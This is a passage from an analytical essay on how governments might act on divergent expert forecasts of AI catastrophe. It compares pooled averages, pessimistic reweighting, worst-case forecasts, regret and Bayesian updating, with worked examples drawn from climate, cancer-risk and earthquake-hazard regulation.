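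Woodward and Bishop (1997), in *How to Decide When Experts Disagree*, give the most direct argument for planning on the pessimist's forecast. They say that when experts' beliefs diverge widely, policymakers may in effect have no usable probabilities. They cite a 1972 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz showing that, in that situation, rational decision rules depend on the extremes of the possible outcomes, not the midpoint. They then apply such rules to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate.

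Woodward and Bishop's analysis, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti describe it, has two stylised experts. One expects moderate damage from warming, as in Nordhaus's base case, and the other expects the damage in his catastrophic scenario. Woodward and Bishop argued that a rational government would choose the policy with the best worst-case payoff, which here means cutting emissions as if the second expert were right. The possibility of learning the true damage later strengthened this conclusion. Aggressive cuts from the start were worthwhile even if the damage turned out to be somewhat less catastrophic than feared.

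The argument is less decisive for AI than it looks. The extremes in Arrow and Hurwicz's result include both the best and worst cases, so a government needs a further reason to consider only the worst. Athanassoglou and Bosetti's own rule uses both. The example also can't distinguish between the two rules compared here, because with only two equally weighted experts, reweighting with k = 2 gives all the weight to the one who predicts catastrophe. It therefore can't show what to do when one expert in 1,000 predicts catastrophe.

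The prospect of learning more can also justify caution without any pessimistic rule. A government can lift restrictions if the danger turns out to be small, but it cannot reverse an extinction. Heal and Millner credit Arrow and Fisher, and separately Henry, with showing in 1974 that keeping options open has a value of its own when decisions are irreversible and more information is coming. A government that minimises expected loss under the pooled forecast can include that value in its calculation.

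### Upper-bound estimates of cancer risk

American regulators have long acted on pessimistic estimates. In September 1986 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued guidelines telling its scientists to look for a "plausible upper bound" on the cancer risk from a substance, instead of a best estimate. Later that year, Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, argued that this practice distorted regulation and might even make the public less safe.

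In their basic example, scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000. Most agencies would use the higher figure. The expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of that. Reweighting with k = 5 would give 5.5 in 100,000, and k = 10 would give the agencies' figure.

The exaggeration compounds when scientists make a cautious choice at every step. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an analyst doubles each one, the result is 32 times too high. The EPA's calculations could assume that plants run at full capacity and that a person spends an entire life at the most polluted spot. For the dry-cleaning chemical perchloroethylene, other analysts tried two values for each of three factors, and the estimates differed by a factor of 35,000.

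Arguments about AI catastrophe often involve multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Suppose one expert gives three steps probabilities of 90%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 9%, and another gives them 30%, 90% and 30%, which multiply to 8.1%. A government that took the higher probability at each step would get 40.5%, more than four times what either expert believes. If it wants the most pessimistic credible forecast, it should compare the experts' overall forecasts rather than their probabilities for each step.

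Exaggerating risks unevenly does more damage than exaggerating them all by the same factor. If substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but regulators overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that this happens even when every agency follows the same guidelines. The EPA used the result from the most sensitive species tested, so a substance tended to look worse the more species scientists had tested it on. For the same reason, the highest AI catastrophe forecast tends to rise with the number of experts.

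In 1985, the EPA decided to reduce the lead in petrol, estimating that this would bring 150,000 children below a potentially hazardous level of lead in their blood and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that petrol with less lead would contain more benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate was extrapolated from workers who had breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air, while the lead estimate included only harms documented at or near existing levels. The two figures were therefore not directly comparable, because the benzene estimate was an upper bound and the lead estimate was close to a lower bound.

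In this case the distortion did no harm. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from service stations was fewer than four cancers a year, and further analysis suggested that the rule would reduce benzene emissions overall. Nichols and Zeckhauser still thought that the government spent too much on carcinogens and too little on other hazards.

Reweighting experts can also distort priorities, but the reweighted figure is never below the pooled forecast and never above k times it. So if one danger's pooled forecast is more than k times another's, reweighting cannot reverse their order. The highest forecast has no such limit. If one expert in 1,000 says 99% and the rest say zero, the pooled forecast is about 0.1%, the reweighted figure at k = 5 is about 0.5%, and the highest forecast is 99%.

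A fivefold error can still change a government's priorities. Suppose all ten experts on another panel agree that a different danger, with the same loss, has a probability of 40%. This danger is more than twice as likely as the AI catastrophe according to the pooled forecasts. At k = 5, the AI catastrophe counts as 60% likely and the other danger still counts as 40% likely. A government dividing a budget between them would put AI first because the AI experts disagree.

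The same problem appears in what Nichols and Zeckhauser call the "chemical A mistake". Chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 for each year of exposure. Chemical B is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that it causes cancer in 1 person in 1,000. Someone who compares the worst cases will choose A, although B's expected risk is only 1 in 20,000. Dislike of risk cannot justify this choice, because both chemicals have the same two possible outcomes, cancer and no cancer. Reweighting leads to the same mistake whenever k is above 2. At k = 5, for example, B's risk counts as 1 in 4,000.

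Nichols and Zeckhauser want scientists to report how likely each estimate is to be correct, and officials to act on the expected value. If people fear cancer more than other causes of death, they say, the government should give a death from cancer more weight and leave the probability unchanged. For AI, this would mean raising the loss above 100. They also warn that officials who know an estimate is inflated may start to discount it. Once officials discount every forecast by some customary amount, an expert who gives an honest number has less influence than one who exaggerates.

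In Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?*, the director of health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration disputes the charge in Congress that risk experts are overcautious. That dispute is about whether regulators' estimates are too high on average, while the argument about misplaced priorities depends on how much the error varies from one risk to another.

*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) later extended the criticism to drug approval. It argues that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug compared with blocking a useful one, partly to avoid blame. Officials deciding on AI restrictions might have the opposite bias if voters blamed them more readily for visible economic losses than for a risk that had not yet materialised.

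### Mean and percentile estimates of earthquake hazard

Engineers who design nuclear power stations also have to act on disputed probabilities. They begin with a hazard analysis that combines many models of where earthquakes occur and how the ground shakes. The models disagree, so the analysis gives a range of estimates for how often shaking will exceed a given strength. Designers need a single estimate, and may use the mean of the range or its 84th percentile, according to *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026).

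A percentile of this kind is a value-at-risk across models. On the panel of ten, the 84th percentile is the second-highest forecast, 50%, and it would stay at 50% if the most pessimistic expert raised their forecast from 70% to 99%. CVaR at the same tail level would rise from 62.5% to about 81%.

Robin McGuire, Allin Cornell and Gabriel Toro argued in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* that decision-makers who need a single figure should always use the mean. They said this fits modern interpretations of probability and the way governments set safety goals and compare costs with benefits.

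The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* gives a more specific reason. An analyst can treat earthquakes in a region as random or model an uncertain number of faults at uncertain locations. Both approaches may give the same mean hazard, but the second attributes much more of the uncertainty to ignorance, so its percentiles lie further apart. A decision that relies on a percentile therefore depends on an essentially arbitrary choice of model.

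This objection applies to both cautious rules for AI forecasts, because the highest forecast and the reweighted figure depend on whether the government counts experts or the hypotheses behind their forecasts as separate views.

The National Academies' panel allowed one exception: the owner of a project has a reason to be cautious now if the mean estimate is likely to change during the project's lifetime. Reinforcing a finished power station after the estimate rises is very expensive, while a lower estimate brings only a modest gain. The right amount of caution then depends on how far the mean might move, rather than on how uncertain it is today. A government that lets companies build AI into hospitals and power grids may face the same problem if removing it later would be expensive.

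As a rough guide to such changes, the panel suggested showing decision-makers each expert's mean hazard and how the decision would differ if it were based on that expert's view alone. The panel admitted that this assumes new evidence may prove one of the present experts right, which need not happen. For AI, this would mean publishing each of the ten forecasts with the policy it supports. In the running example, eight forecasts support continued development and two support restrictions.

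Outliers also influence the mean. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a release of maps from the 2023 US hazard model, warns that a few outlying models can dominate the average. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas describe two sets of American studies from the late 1980s and early 1990s that reached broadly similar medians for the same sites. One set allowed for much more uncertainty, so its mean estimates were significantly higher.

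Not all regulators have followed the advice to use the mean. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors that the 84th percentile is a starting point for a cautious design, which should withstand shaking expected once in 10,000 years. It also tells them to judge caution over the whole process, because engineers may later add safety margins or use up existing ones.

Canada has used the maximum to map earthquake hazard. Adams, Halchuk and Weichert describe the national hazard model that the country released for comment in 1996 as a basis for its building code. At each location, the map shows the largest of four values: two from complete models of earthquake sources, one from a specific large earthquake off the west coast, and a minimum value for quiet regions. This avoids the worst problems of a maximum because the scientists chose a short list of models themselves and used median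 shaking instead of adding more caution. A government could do the same with a few carefully documented AI scenarios, but not safely with an open survey.

### Drawing the line between credible and not credible

A government that uses the most pessimistic credible forecast needs a defensible way to exclude some forecasts. Physical limits sometimes provide one. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *External Hazards* lets operators plan for a "maximum credible event" in certain cases, if they have a sound argument about the physical process, including how it might change in future. For example, a neighbouring site cannot release more toxic gas than its tanks hold. But such a limit applies to an event's severity, not its probability, and the only obvious upper limit on the probability of an AI catastrophe is 100%.

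The same guidance lets designers ignore natural hazards that occur less than once in ten million years. A government could adopt a similar cutoff for AI disasters, but it would exclude very low forecasts, which do not affect the most pessimistic one.

Another possibility is to use a statistical test to decide which forecasts are credible. The EPA defined its upper bound as the largest value of a term in its risk model that the data could not reject at the 95% confidence level. This usually doubled or tripled the estimate, and occasionally raised it by several orders of magnitude. For AI catastrophe, the only direct data are the years in which none has happened. If the yearly probability is a constant $r$, the chance of $n$ such years is $(1-r)^n$, and the test rejects every $r$ for which this is below 5%. Ten years without a catastrophe reject only yearly risks above 26%. The panel's highest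 forecast, 70%, corresponds to a yearly risk of 1.6% if the deadline is 2100, and rejecting it would take about 184 years without a catastrophe.

A likelihood threshold can use indirect evidence as well. The likelihood of an expert's view, $\ell_j$, is the probability that the expert gave to what has since been observed. The government keeps expert $j$ in the credible set if

$$\ell_j \ \ge\ c\,\max_i \ell_i$$

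where $c$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. With a large amount of data and a single unknown quantity, $c$ = 0.15 gives roughly the same range as a 95% confidence level.

In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' probability for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 0.27 times the domain experts'. On this question alone, a threshold of 0.15 would keep both groups, and one of 0.3 would exclude the superforecasters. Excluding them would change the highest forecast only if one of them had given it. It would be unwise to exclude anyone on the basis of one question.

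Anyone can check a likelihood threshold, and a government can fix $c$ before it sees the results. But the threshold only distinguishes between experts who made different predictions about things that have already happened. Two experts who agree about the next five years and disagree about 2100 will have the same likelihood, so both stay in the set. The highest credible forecast also drops suddenly from 70% to 50% if the likelihood ratio of the expert at 70% falls from just above $c$ to just below it.

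Requiring forecasts to obey the laws of probability, as the solar energy study did, is a weaker test but easier to defend. A government could also reject forecasts of exactly 0 or 100%, because no evidence could change the mind of someone who held them and followed Bayes' rule. This would exclude the most extreme answers in the 2023 survey, but a forecast of 99.9% would still pass.

The government could instead count a probability as credible only if experts with at least a fifth of the starting weight give that probability or a higher one. On the panel of ten, the highest credible probability would then be 50%, which is the value-at-risk at α = 0.8. On a panel of 1,000, one newcomer could hardly change the highest credible probability. CVaR at k = 5 averages the forecasts within the same fifth of the weight, which gives 60% on the panel of ten. A government that finds it easier to say how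 much support a view needs than to judge individual experts could use that required share to choose k, although it would still have to settle the starting weights.

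## Choosing between policies when each has its own worst-case weights

In the running example, restrictions halve every expert's probability of catastrophe, so the experts who give the highest probabilities under continued development also give the highest under restrictions. Reweighting therefore shifts weight to the same experts whichever policy the government is judging. At k = 2, the government can halve the 31% risk under continued development to get the risk under restrictions.

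This no longer works if experts disagree about what a policy would do, and some people think that slowing down could make a catastrophe more likely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. In this illustrative scenario, capping the leader's monthly risk lowers the leader's own probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%, ignoring the follower. But it raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the follower keeps racing and can catch up when AI systems are at their most dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project supports an international slowdown, but says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that if the agreement collapsed, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power.

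### Three camps and two policies

Suppose that experts fall into three camps with equal starting weights. All the numbers are invented.

| Camp | Probability of catastrophe if development proceeds | Probability if the government pauses it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause sceptics | 2% | 30% |
| Moderates | 6% | 10% |
| Pause supporters | 32% | 15% |
| Average | 13.3% | 18.3% |

The example assumes that a pause has no downside beyond the risk of catastrophe, so the government only needs to compare probabilities. With k = 1.5, no camp can have more than half of the weight, so the reweighted probability for each policy is the average of its two highest forecasts. For proceeding, those come from the moderates and the pause supporters and average 19%. For pausing, they come from the pause sceptics and the pause supporters and average 22.5%, so the government lets development proceed.

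The worst-case probabilities for the two policies come from different weights on the three camps. The weights that give 19% for proceeding give only 12.5% for pausing, and the weights that give 22.5% for pausing give 17% for proceeding. No weighting gives both 19% for proceeding and 22.5% for pausing, even without the limit of one half. A government that announced "a cautious estimate of 19%" would mislead people, since it has a different cautious estimate for each policy.

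Adopting one forecaster's view avoids this problem because the same belief then applies to every policy. The pause supporters have the highest forecast, a 32% risk without a pause, and think a pause would cut it to 15%. A government that adopts their view therefore pauses, but it ignores the pause sceptics' forecast of a 30% risk with a pause.

At k = 3, the government uses the highest forecast for each policy separately. It also pauses, but only narrowly, because it compares 32% for proceeding with 30% for pausing. The switch from proceeding to pausing comes at a k of about 2.45. If pausing had drawbacks equivalent to 5 percentage points of risk, it would still be better on the pause supporters' view, with a total of 20 against 32 for proceeding. At k = 3, however, the government would proceed, because pausing would total 35 against 32. On the panel of ten, a large enough k gave the same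 answer as the most pessimistic credible forecast only because every expert there thought restrictions would halve the risk.

Now suppose the pause sceptics lower their forecast for a pause from 30% to 16%.

| | Proceed | Pause (sceptics say 30%) | Pause (sceptics say 16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.3% | 18.3% | 13.7% |
| Reweighted, k = 1.5 | 19% | 22.5% | 15.5% |
| Reweighted, k = 3 | 32% | 30% | 16% |

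Proceeding is still better on the averages, by a third of a percentage point, but pausing is better by 3.5 points on the reweighted figures at k = 1.5. Any k above about 1.04 changes the decision to pausing.

If the sceptics put the risk of a pause at 30%, a moderately pessimistic government still proceeds, because it has to be pessimistic about the pause as well. If they put it at 16%, the three camps' estimates for a pause range only from 10% to 16%, so pessimistic reweighting cannot raise that risk much, while their estimates for proceeding still range from 2% to 32%. Other things being equal, caution about disagreement favours the policy whose risk experts agree on more. It would favour proceeding if the camps disagreed more about pausing than about proceeding.

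Reweighting outcomes could not have changed the decision here, because it multiplies both averages by k. Their order stays the same until both reach the maximum probability of 1, where they are equal.

### Least favourable weights

The decision to proceed when the sceptics say 30% is odd. The government evaluates proceeding at 19% by giving half the weight to the moderates and half to the pause supporters. Anyone who believed in those weights would pause, because they put the risk of a pause at only 12.5%.

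The oddity disappears if the government can choose a mixed policy, which is a lottery over policies with fixed odds. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the benefit with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if both choose the same side and loses otherwise. If that player always chooses left, the worst case is a certain loss. If the player decides by tossing a coin, the average result is zero whatever the opponent chooses.

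If the government pauses with probability $x$, the risk in percent is $2+28x$ according to the sceptics, $6+4x$ according to the moderates and $32-17x$ according to the supporters. At $x=1/6$, these risks are 6.7%, 6.7% and 29.2%. With $k=1.5$, the reweighted risk is 17.9%, which is lower than for either policy alone and the lowest of any lottery between the two.

Now suppose the pessimist has to choose the weights first, and the government then picks the best policy against them. The pessimist does best by giving about 27% to the sceptics, 23% to the moderates and 50% to the supporters. Under these "least favourable" weights, proceeding and pausing both have a risk of 17.9%, and the government cannot do better than that. Every policy is equally good, including the one-in-six lottery, so the lottery is an optimal choice for someone who uses only these weights.

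The minimax theorem says that the two calculations always give the same number. If $L_j(x)$ is the expected loss of mixed policy $x$ according to camp $j$, and $v$ stands for the permitted weights, then

$$\min_x\max_v\sum_j v_jL_j(x)=\max_v\min_x\sum_j v_jL_j(x)$$

*Statistical minimax theorems via nonstandard analysis* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2022) states the standard version of the theorem for problems with finitely many possible states of the world. This version still applies when the weights are limited, because we can treat the extreme cases as the states. With three camps and k = 1.5, every permitted set of weights is a mixture of three extreme cases, each of which splits the weight equally between two camps. The paper also notes that the theorem fails without randomised decisions. In the example, if the government must either proceed or pause outright, the left side is 19%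 and the right side is still 17.9%.

Sometimes no lottery is necessary. When the sceptics say 16%, the least favourable weights are half on the sceptics and half on the supporters. With these weights, the risk is 17% for proceeding and 15.5% for pausing, so pausing outright is the best choice.

When there are many policies, Aradillas Fernández and colleagues recommend a simple algorithm. It starts with equal odds on every policy, finds the worst case for that mixture, lowers the odds of policies that do badly in it, and repeats. It then returns the average of all the mixtures. The algorithm needs at most $2M^2\ln(I)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, rounded up, to get within ε of the lowest possible worst-case loss, where $M$ is the largest possible loss and $I$ is the number of policies. With ten policies, a maximum loss of 100 and an ε of 1, the limit is 46,052 rounds. Each round is quick for CVaR because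 finding the worst-case weights only requires sorting the camps.

Few governments would roll a die to decide whether to pause AI development. The lottery also helps only if the government applies its pessimistic weights before the roll. If it recalculates afterward, it faces a 19% risk in five cases out of six and 22.5% in the sixth, for an average of 19.6%, which is worse than proceeding without a lottery. A partial pause could replace the lottery only if every camp thought the risk changed in proportion to the size of the pause. It does not in Gan's scenario, where a leading country that slows down a little can raise the risk, even though a full pause by both countries lowers it.

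### Reweighting the difference between policies

The government could reweight the difference in risk between the policies instead of judging each policy separately. When the sceptics' estimate is 30%, proceeding rather than pausing lowers the risk by 28 points according to the sceptics and 4 according to the moderates, but raises it by 17 according to the supporters. At k = 1.5, proceeding is 6.5 points riskier than pausing under the worst permitted weights, but 16 points less risky under other permitted weights.

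A government that changes its policy only when the change looks safe under all permitted weights would therefore keep whatever policy it already has. It could instead choose by regret, which does not favour the current policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) defines regret as a policy's expected loss minus that of the best policy under the same probabilities. The highest regret is 6.5 points for proceeding and 16 for pausing, so a government that minimises its highest regret proceeds.

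When the sceptics say 16%, judging each policy separately favours pausing, but comparing the highest regrets favours proceeding. The highest regret is still 6.5 points for proceeding and falls to 9 for pausing. The methods disagree because only regret includes the sceptics' 2% forecast for proceeding, which makes pausing look much worse to them by comparison. Judging each policy separately ignores that forecast because it is the lowest of the three.

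One argument for using differences is that they cancel risks that no policy can change. Suppose the sceptics, still at 30% for a pause, discover a danger that adds 20 points to their forecasts for both policies. This gives the government no new reason to prefer either one. Yet at k = 3, the separate figure for pausing rises from 30% to 50%, while the figure for proceeding stays at 32%. The government therefore switches from pausing to proceeding, even though the differences have not changed.

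Regret also has a defect, because adding a policy that nobody chooses can change the decision. With the sceptics at 16%, add a third policy to which the sceptics give 40% and the moderates and supporters give 0%. The highest regret becomes 19 points for proceeding, 12.5 for pausing and 16 for the new policy, so the government switches from proceeding to pausing even though it rejects the new policy. The separate figures for proceeding and pausing do not change.

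Lotteries also help when the aim is to minimise the highest regret. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that this rule always leads to a lottery when there are two options and each is better under some permitted belief. In the original example, the government would pause with probability 6.5/(6.5 + 16), or 29%, and its highest regret would fall to 4.6 points. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) finds that the rule picks one option outright when the same option is better under every permitted belief.

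It makes sense to look for such agreement first. Kanyako, Baker and Anthoff, in *Low carbon energy R&D portfolios that are robust*, compared 243 ways to divide research money among five energy technologies. They combined three sets of expert forecasts with three models of climate damage, and discarded any portfolio that another one beat under all nine combinations. Under a carbon tax of $125 a tonne, 16 portfolios remained, and all of them invested heavily in solar power and electricity from biomass. There were 37 left under a $50 tax and 56 with no climate policy. A strict policy kept warming low, so the damage models' estimates had less room to differ.

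### Expert disagreement about an ocean collapse

*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks Under Model Uncertainty Aversion* (Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, 2017) examines how disagreement changes with policy. In its model, a government decides how much to spend today on cutting greenhouse gas emissions, or abatement. More abatement leaves less money for consumption now but lowers the probability of a catastrophe later. Each expert $j$ has a starting weight and a curve $p_j(a)$, which gives the probability of catastrophe at each level of abatement $a$.

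Berger and colleagues use the smooth ambiguity model, whose curved function gives more influence to bad prospects. They measure disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities. Its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{da}\mathrm{Var}\big[p_j(a)\big]=2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[p_j(a),\,p_j'(a)\big]$$

Abatement reduces disagreement when the more pessimistic experts also tend to think that it lowers the risk faster. A government that dislikes disagreement then benefits in two ways, because the average risk falls and the experts' estimates move closer together. Berger and colleagues prove that in this case the government abates more than one that maximises expected welfare, provided that its dislike of disagreement does not grow as its prospects improve. It abates less if abatement increases disagreement and its dislike of disagreement is constant.

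If the government's dislike of disagreement fades as prospects improve, it has a reason to abate even when disagreement is constant. Berger and colleagues call this effect "ambiguity prudence" and asked whether it matters more than the change in disagreement.

The data came from earlier interviews with 12 leading climate scientists about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of currents that carries heat northward. The interviewers asked how likely warming by 2100 was to cause or irreversibly trigger a collapse. One scientist did not answer and three considered a collapse impossible. For 2°C of warming, four scientists gave a probability of at least 5%. For 4°C, three gave at least 40%. For 6°C, two gave 90%, while the three sceptics stayed at zero. Disagreement therefore grew with warming and fell with abatement.

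Berger and colleagues isolated the effect of falling disagreement by choosing a form of the curved function that involves no ambiguity prudence. Dislike of disagreement then raised the effective probability of collapse and made it climb more steeply with each degree of warming, so abatement became more valuable. They isolated ambiguity prudence by inventing experts whose curves were parallel, which kept disagreement constant. Ambiguity prudence then had a barely visible effect unless the dislike of disagreement was very strong. They concluded that the way disagreement changes with abatement matters far more than ambiguity prudence.

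They then modeled the collapse as a permanent 20% loss of economic output in DICE, the climate and economy model that Woodward and Bishop had also used. The table shows the best policy for different degrees of aversion to risk and to disagreement.

| Aversion to risk | Aversion to disagreement | Emissions 2010–2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Cut compared with standard DICE | Cost of emitting a tonne in 2015 | Warming by 2100 |
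|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE, no collapse | – | 3,813 | – | $17.7 | 3.1°C |
| 0 | 0 | 3,301 | 13.4% | $20.4 | 2.91°C |
| 1 | 1 | 3,230 | 15.3% | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | 3,096 | 18.8% | $21.5 | 2.84°C |
| 10 | 10 | 2,195 | 42.4% | $27.0 | 2.50°C |

Disagreement does not affect the 42.4% in the last row, because only the experts' average probability matters when the two aversions are equal. Raising aversion to disagreement from 1 to 10 while keeping aversion to risk at 1 isolates the effect of disliking disagreement, and it increases the cut in emissions by only 3.5 percentage points. At the resulting level of warming, the experts' average probability of collapse is 6.2%, and the government acts as if it were 7.2%. Reweighting the experts with a k of about 1.16 would have the same effect, which is very mild pessimism compared with k = 2 or 5.

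The effect of aversion to disagreement depends heavily on the size of the loss. With aversion to risk at 4, raising aversion to disagreement from 0 to 10 lowers emissions by 1.3% if the collapse costs 10% of output, 8.1% if it costs 20%, and 19.8% if it costs 30%. Berger and colleagues call the 20% loss speculative. They also acknowledge that their model leaves out learning and that there are few estimates of how averse to disagreement a government should be. Some of the convergence occurs because they set every expert's probability to zero at zero warming. That is reasonable for an ocean collapse caused by warming, but no level of AI restrictions short of a permanent global ban has an agreed risk of zero.

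### Asking forecasters about each AI policy

To find out whether AI experts also converge as policy becomes stricter, a government would have to ask each expert for a separate probability under each policy, as the solar study did for three levels of research funding. Most existing forecasts do not provide this. The Forecasting Research Institute made its forecasts conditional on the pace of AI progress, but progress might be slow because of a treaty or a technical obstacle, and the danger could be different in each case. Forecasts that specify no policy include a guess about what governments will do. The institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

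Saeri and colleagues came closer with their two scenarios. Eighteen of the 24 risks had an average probability of catastrophe above 10% in one scenario, but only five did in the scenario with pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. Averages don't show whether disagreement also fell, but the researchers have published their data, so someone could check.

The survey has to keep each expert's answers together, because regret and the least favourable weights depend on who gave which forecast. The separate reweighted figures can be calculated from just the list of forecasts for each policy. In the original example, suppose the sceptics and the supporters swap their forecasts for a pause, so that the sceptics say 15% and the supporters 30%. The separate figures at k = 1.5 are still 19% and 22.5%, but the supporters now think a pause would reduce the risk by only 2 points, and proceeding is better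 under every permitted set of weights.

The wording of the survey question also matters. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the US and China adopt his team's plan for a verified slowdown, and thinks that losing control of AI is more likely than not if the race continues. His team thinks the plan, or something like it, has a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If it does happen, governments are probably unusually cooperative, which might lower the risk even without the plan. The difference between the two forecasts could therefore overstate the plan's effect. To avoid this, the survey could ask what would happen if governments as they are today adopted the policy on a given date.

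It should also say how long a pause would last and what would follow it. In Gan's scenario, a 24-month pause by both countries leads to a catastrophe with probability 7% if the danger ends once one country reaches AI that surpasses top human experts. If the other country's development stays dangerous until it reaches that level too, the probability is 79%. Without a pause, the probability is 80% on the first assumption and must be at least as high on the second. Two experts who differed only on this point would therefore be at most 20 points apart about a race but 72 points apart about a pause. The pause is still safer on both assumptions, but the experts disagree more under the more cautious policy, the opposite of what Berger and colleagues found for the ocean collapse.

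## Revising the reweighted forecast when evidence arrives

A government that reweights experts will have to do so again as new evidence about AI arrives. It first updates the starting weights according to how well each expert predicted the evidence, then asks each expert for a new catastrophe forecast in light of it. Finally, it applies CVaR from scratch to the new weights and forecasts.

### Updating the weights and the forecasts

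If expert $j$ has starting weight $w_j$ and gave the evidence probability $\ell_j$, the new starting weight is

$$w_j'=\frac{w_j\,\ell_j}{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}$$

This is Bayes' rule, with each weight treated as the probability that the expert's view is right. Averaging the new forecasts with these weights is called Bayesian model averaging, which Hill (2024), in *Confidence, consensus and aggregation*, describes as a popular way to deal with several models at once.

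Suppose the government asks the panel of ten how likely it is that AI will cause a particular kind of serious accident within two years. The two most pessimistic experts say 80%, and the other eight say 40%. Two years pass without such an accident. The pessimists had given this outcome a 20% chance, and the others had given it 60%. Each pessimist's weight therefore falls from 10% to 3.8%, and each of the others' rises to 11.5%. One pessimist also lowers their catastrophe forecast from 70% to 60%, and the other from 50% to 40%, while the remaining eight experts keep theirs.

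| Stage | Pooled forecast | Reweighted, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 16.3% | 60% |
| New weights, old forecasts | 9.6% | 35% |
| New weights, new forecasts | 8.8% | 31% |

This method changes the weight on an expert's whole view because of one prediction. On the Mathematical Olympiad question from the 2022 tournament, for example, Bayes' rule would cut a superforecaster's weight by almost three quarters relative to a domain expert's, although the result provides little evidence about whether humans could control a very capable AI. Hill makes a related complaint about ordinary averaging, which gives each expert a single weight even if they know much more about one subject than another. A government could reduce the problem by asking experts separately when AI will become very capable and what would happen then, and keeping a different set of weights for each question.

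### Why the shifted weights should not be carried forward

Before the evidence arrived, reweighting with k = 5 gave each of the two pessimists half the weight. If the government had updated those shifted weights, each pessimist would still have half, because they predicted the evidence equally badly. The reweighted forecast would be 50%, and it would have fallen only because the pessimists lowered their estimates. The other eight experts predicted the evidence better, but their weights would stay at zero whatever evidence came later.

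Reweighting the shifted weights would also apply the same caution twice. With k = 5, two rounds can multiply some weights by 25. There may also be no single set of shifted weights to keep, because the worst-case weights can differ between policies.

A more defensible alternative is to update every set of weights that the original limit allowed, then use the worst of the results. On the panel, this also gives 50%. The most pessimistic expert keeps half the weight, which is 13 times that expert's new starting weight of 3.8%. This makes sense if the government still thinks its original weights could be wrong by a factor of five. Reweighting from scratch instead assumes that the updated weights could be wrong by that much, and evidence against the pessimists counts for more.

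The density-ratio class avoids this choice because updating every permitted set of weights gives the same result as updating the starting weights and then applying the limit.

### A plan that reverses whatever the evidence shows

Reweighting from scratch can lead a government to abandon a policy for reasons that it could have foreseen. Suppose four equally weighted experts give these probabilities of catastrophe:

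| Expert | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 9% |
| B | 10% | 9% |
| C | 0% | 3% |
| D | 4% | 3% |

A and B are certain that a forthcoming test of a safety technique will fail, and C and D are certain that it will succeed. The result will discredit one pair and leave each expert in the other with half the weight, but it won't change anyone's catastrophe forecast.

With k = 2, the government averages the worst half of the weight. That means two experts before the test and one afterwards.

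| Rule | Before the test | If A and B are right | If C and D are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | X (3.5% against 6%) | X (5% against 9%) | X (2% against 3%) |
| CVaR, k = 2 | X (7% against 9%) | Y (9% against 10%) | Y (3% against 4%) |
| Highest forecast | Y (9% against 10%) | Y (9% against 10%) | Y (3% against 4%) |

The government chooses X before the test but prefers Y afterwards, whatever the result. It would not reverse its choice here if it used the plain average or the highest forecast.

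The reversal happens because the test reveals which pair of experts is right, and the risk of Y depends on that. The risk of X depends mainly on which member of the pair is right, which remains unknown after the test. Before the test, the pessimist can put all the weight on A and B together, but no more than half on B alone. Afterwards, the limit is recalculated for the two remaining experts, so the pessimist can put all the weight on B.

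The evidence need not be conclusive. If each expert gave only a 90% probability to the result they expected, the government would still switch to Y whichever result came in, but at 80% it would stay with X.

Reweighting outcomes would not cause a reversal in this example, because it just doubles the pooled forecasts. It can cause one when outcomes vary in size, as Gagne and Dayan show in *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (2021). In their example, a decision-maker has a 90% chance of gaining 2 and a 10% chance of facing a second choice, between a certain 0 and a gamble with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 2. At the start, planning to take the gamble gives an average of 0.7 in the worst tenth of cases, compared with 0 for the safe option. But a decision-maker who reaches the second choice and again looks at the worst tenth of cases sees a loss of 2, and takes the safe option.

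### Which measures are consistent over time

A risk measure is time consistent if calculating today's figure in two stages gives the same answer as applying the measure directly to the final losses. In the two-stage calculation, the decision-maker works out the figure that each possible piece of evidence would lead to, then applies the measure to those figures.

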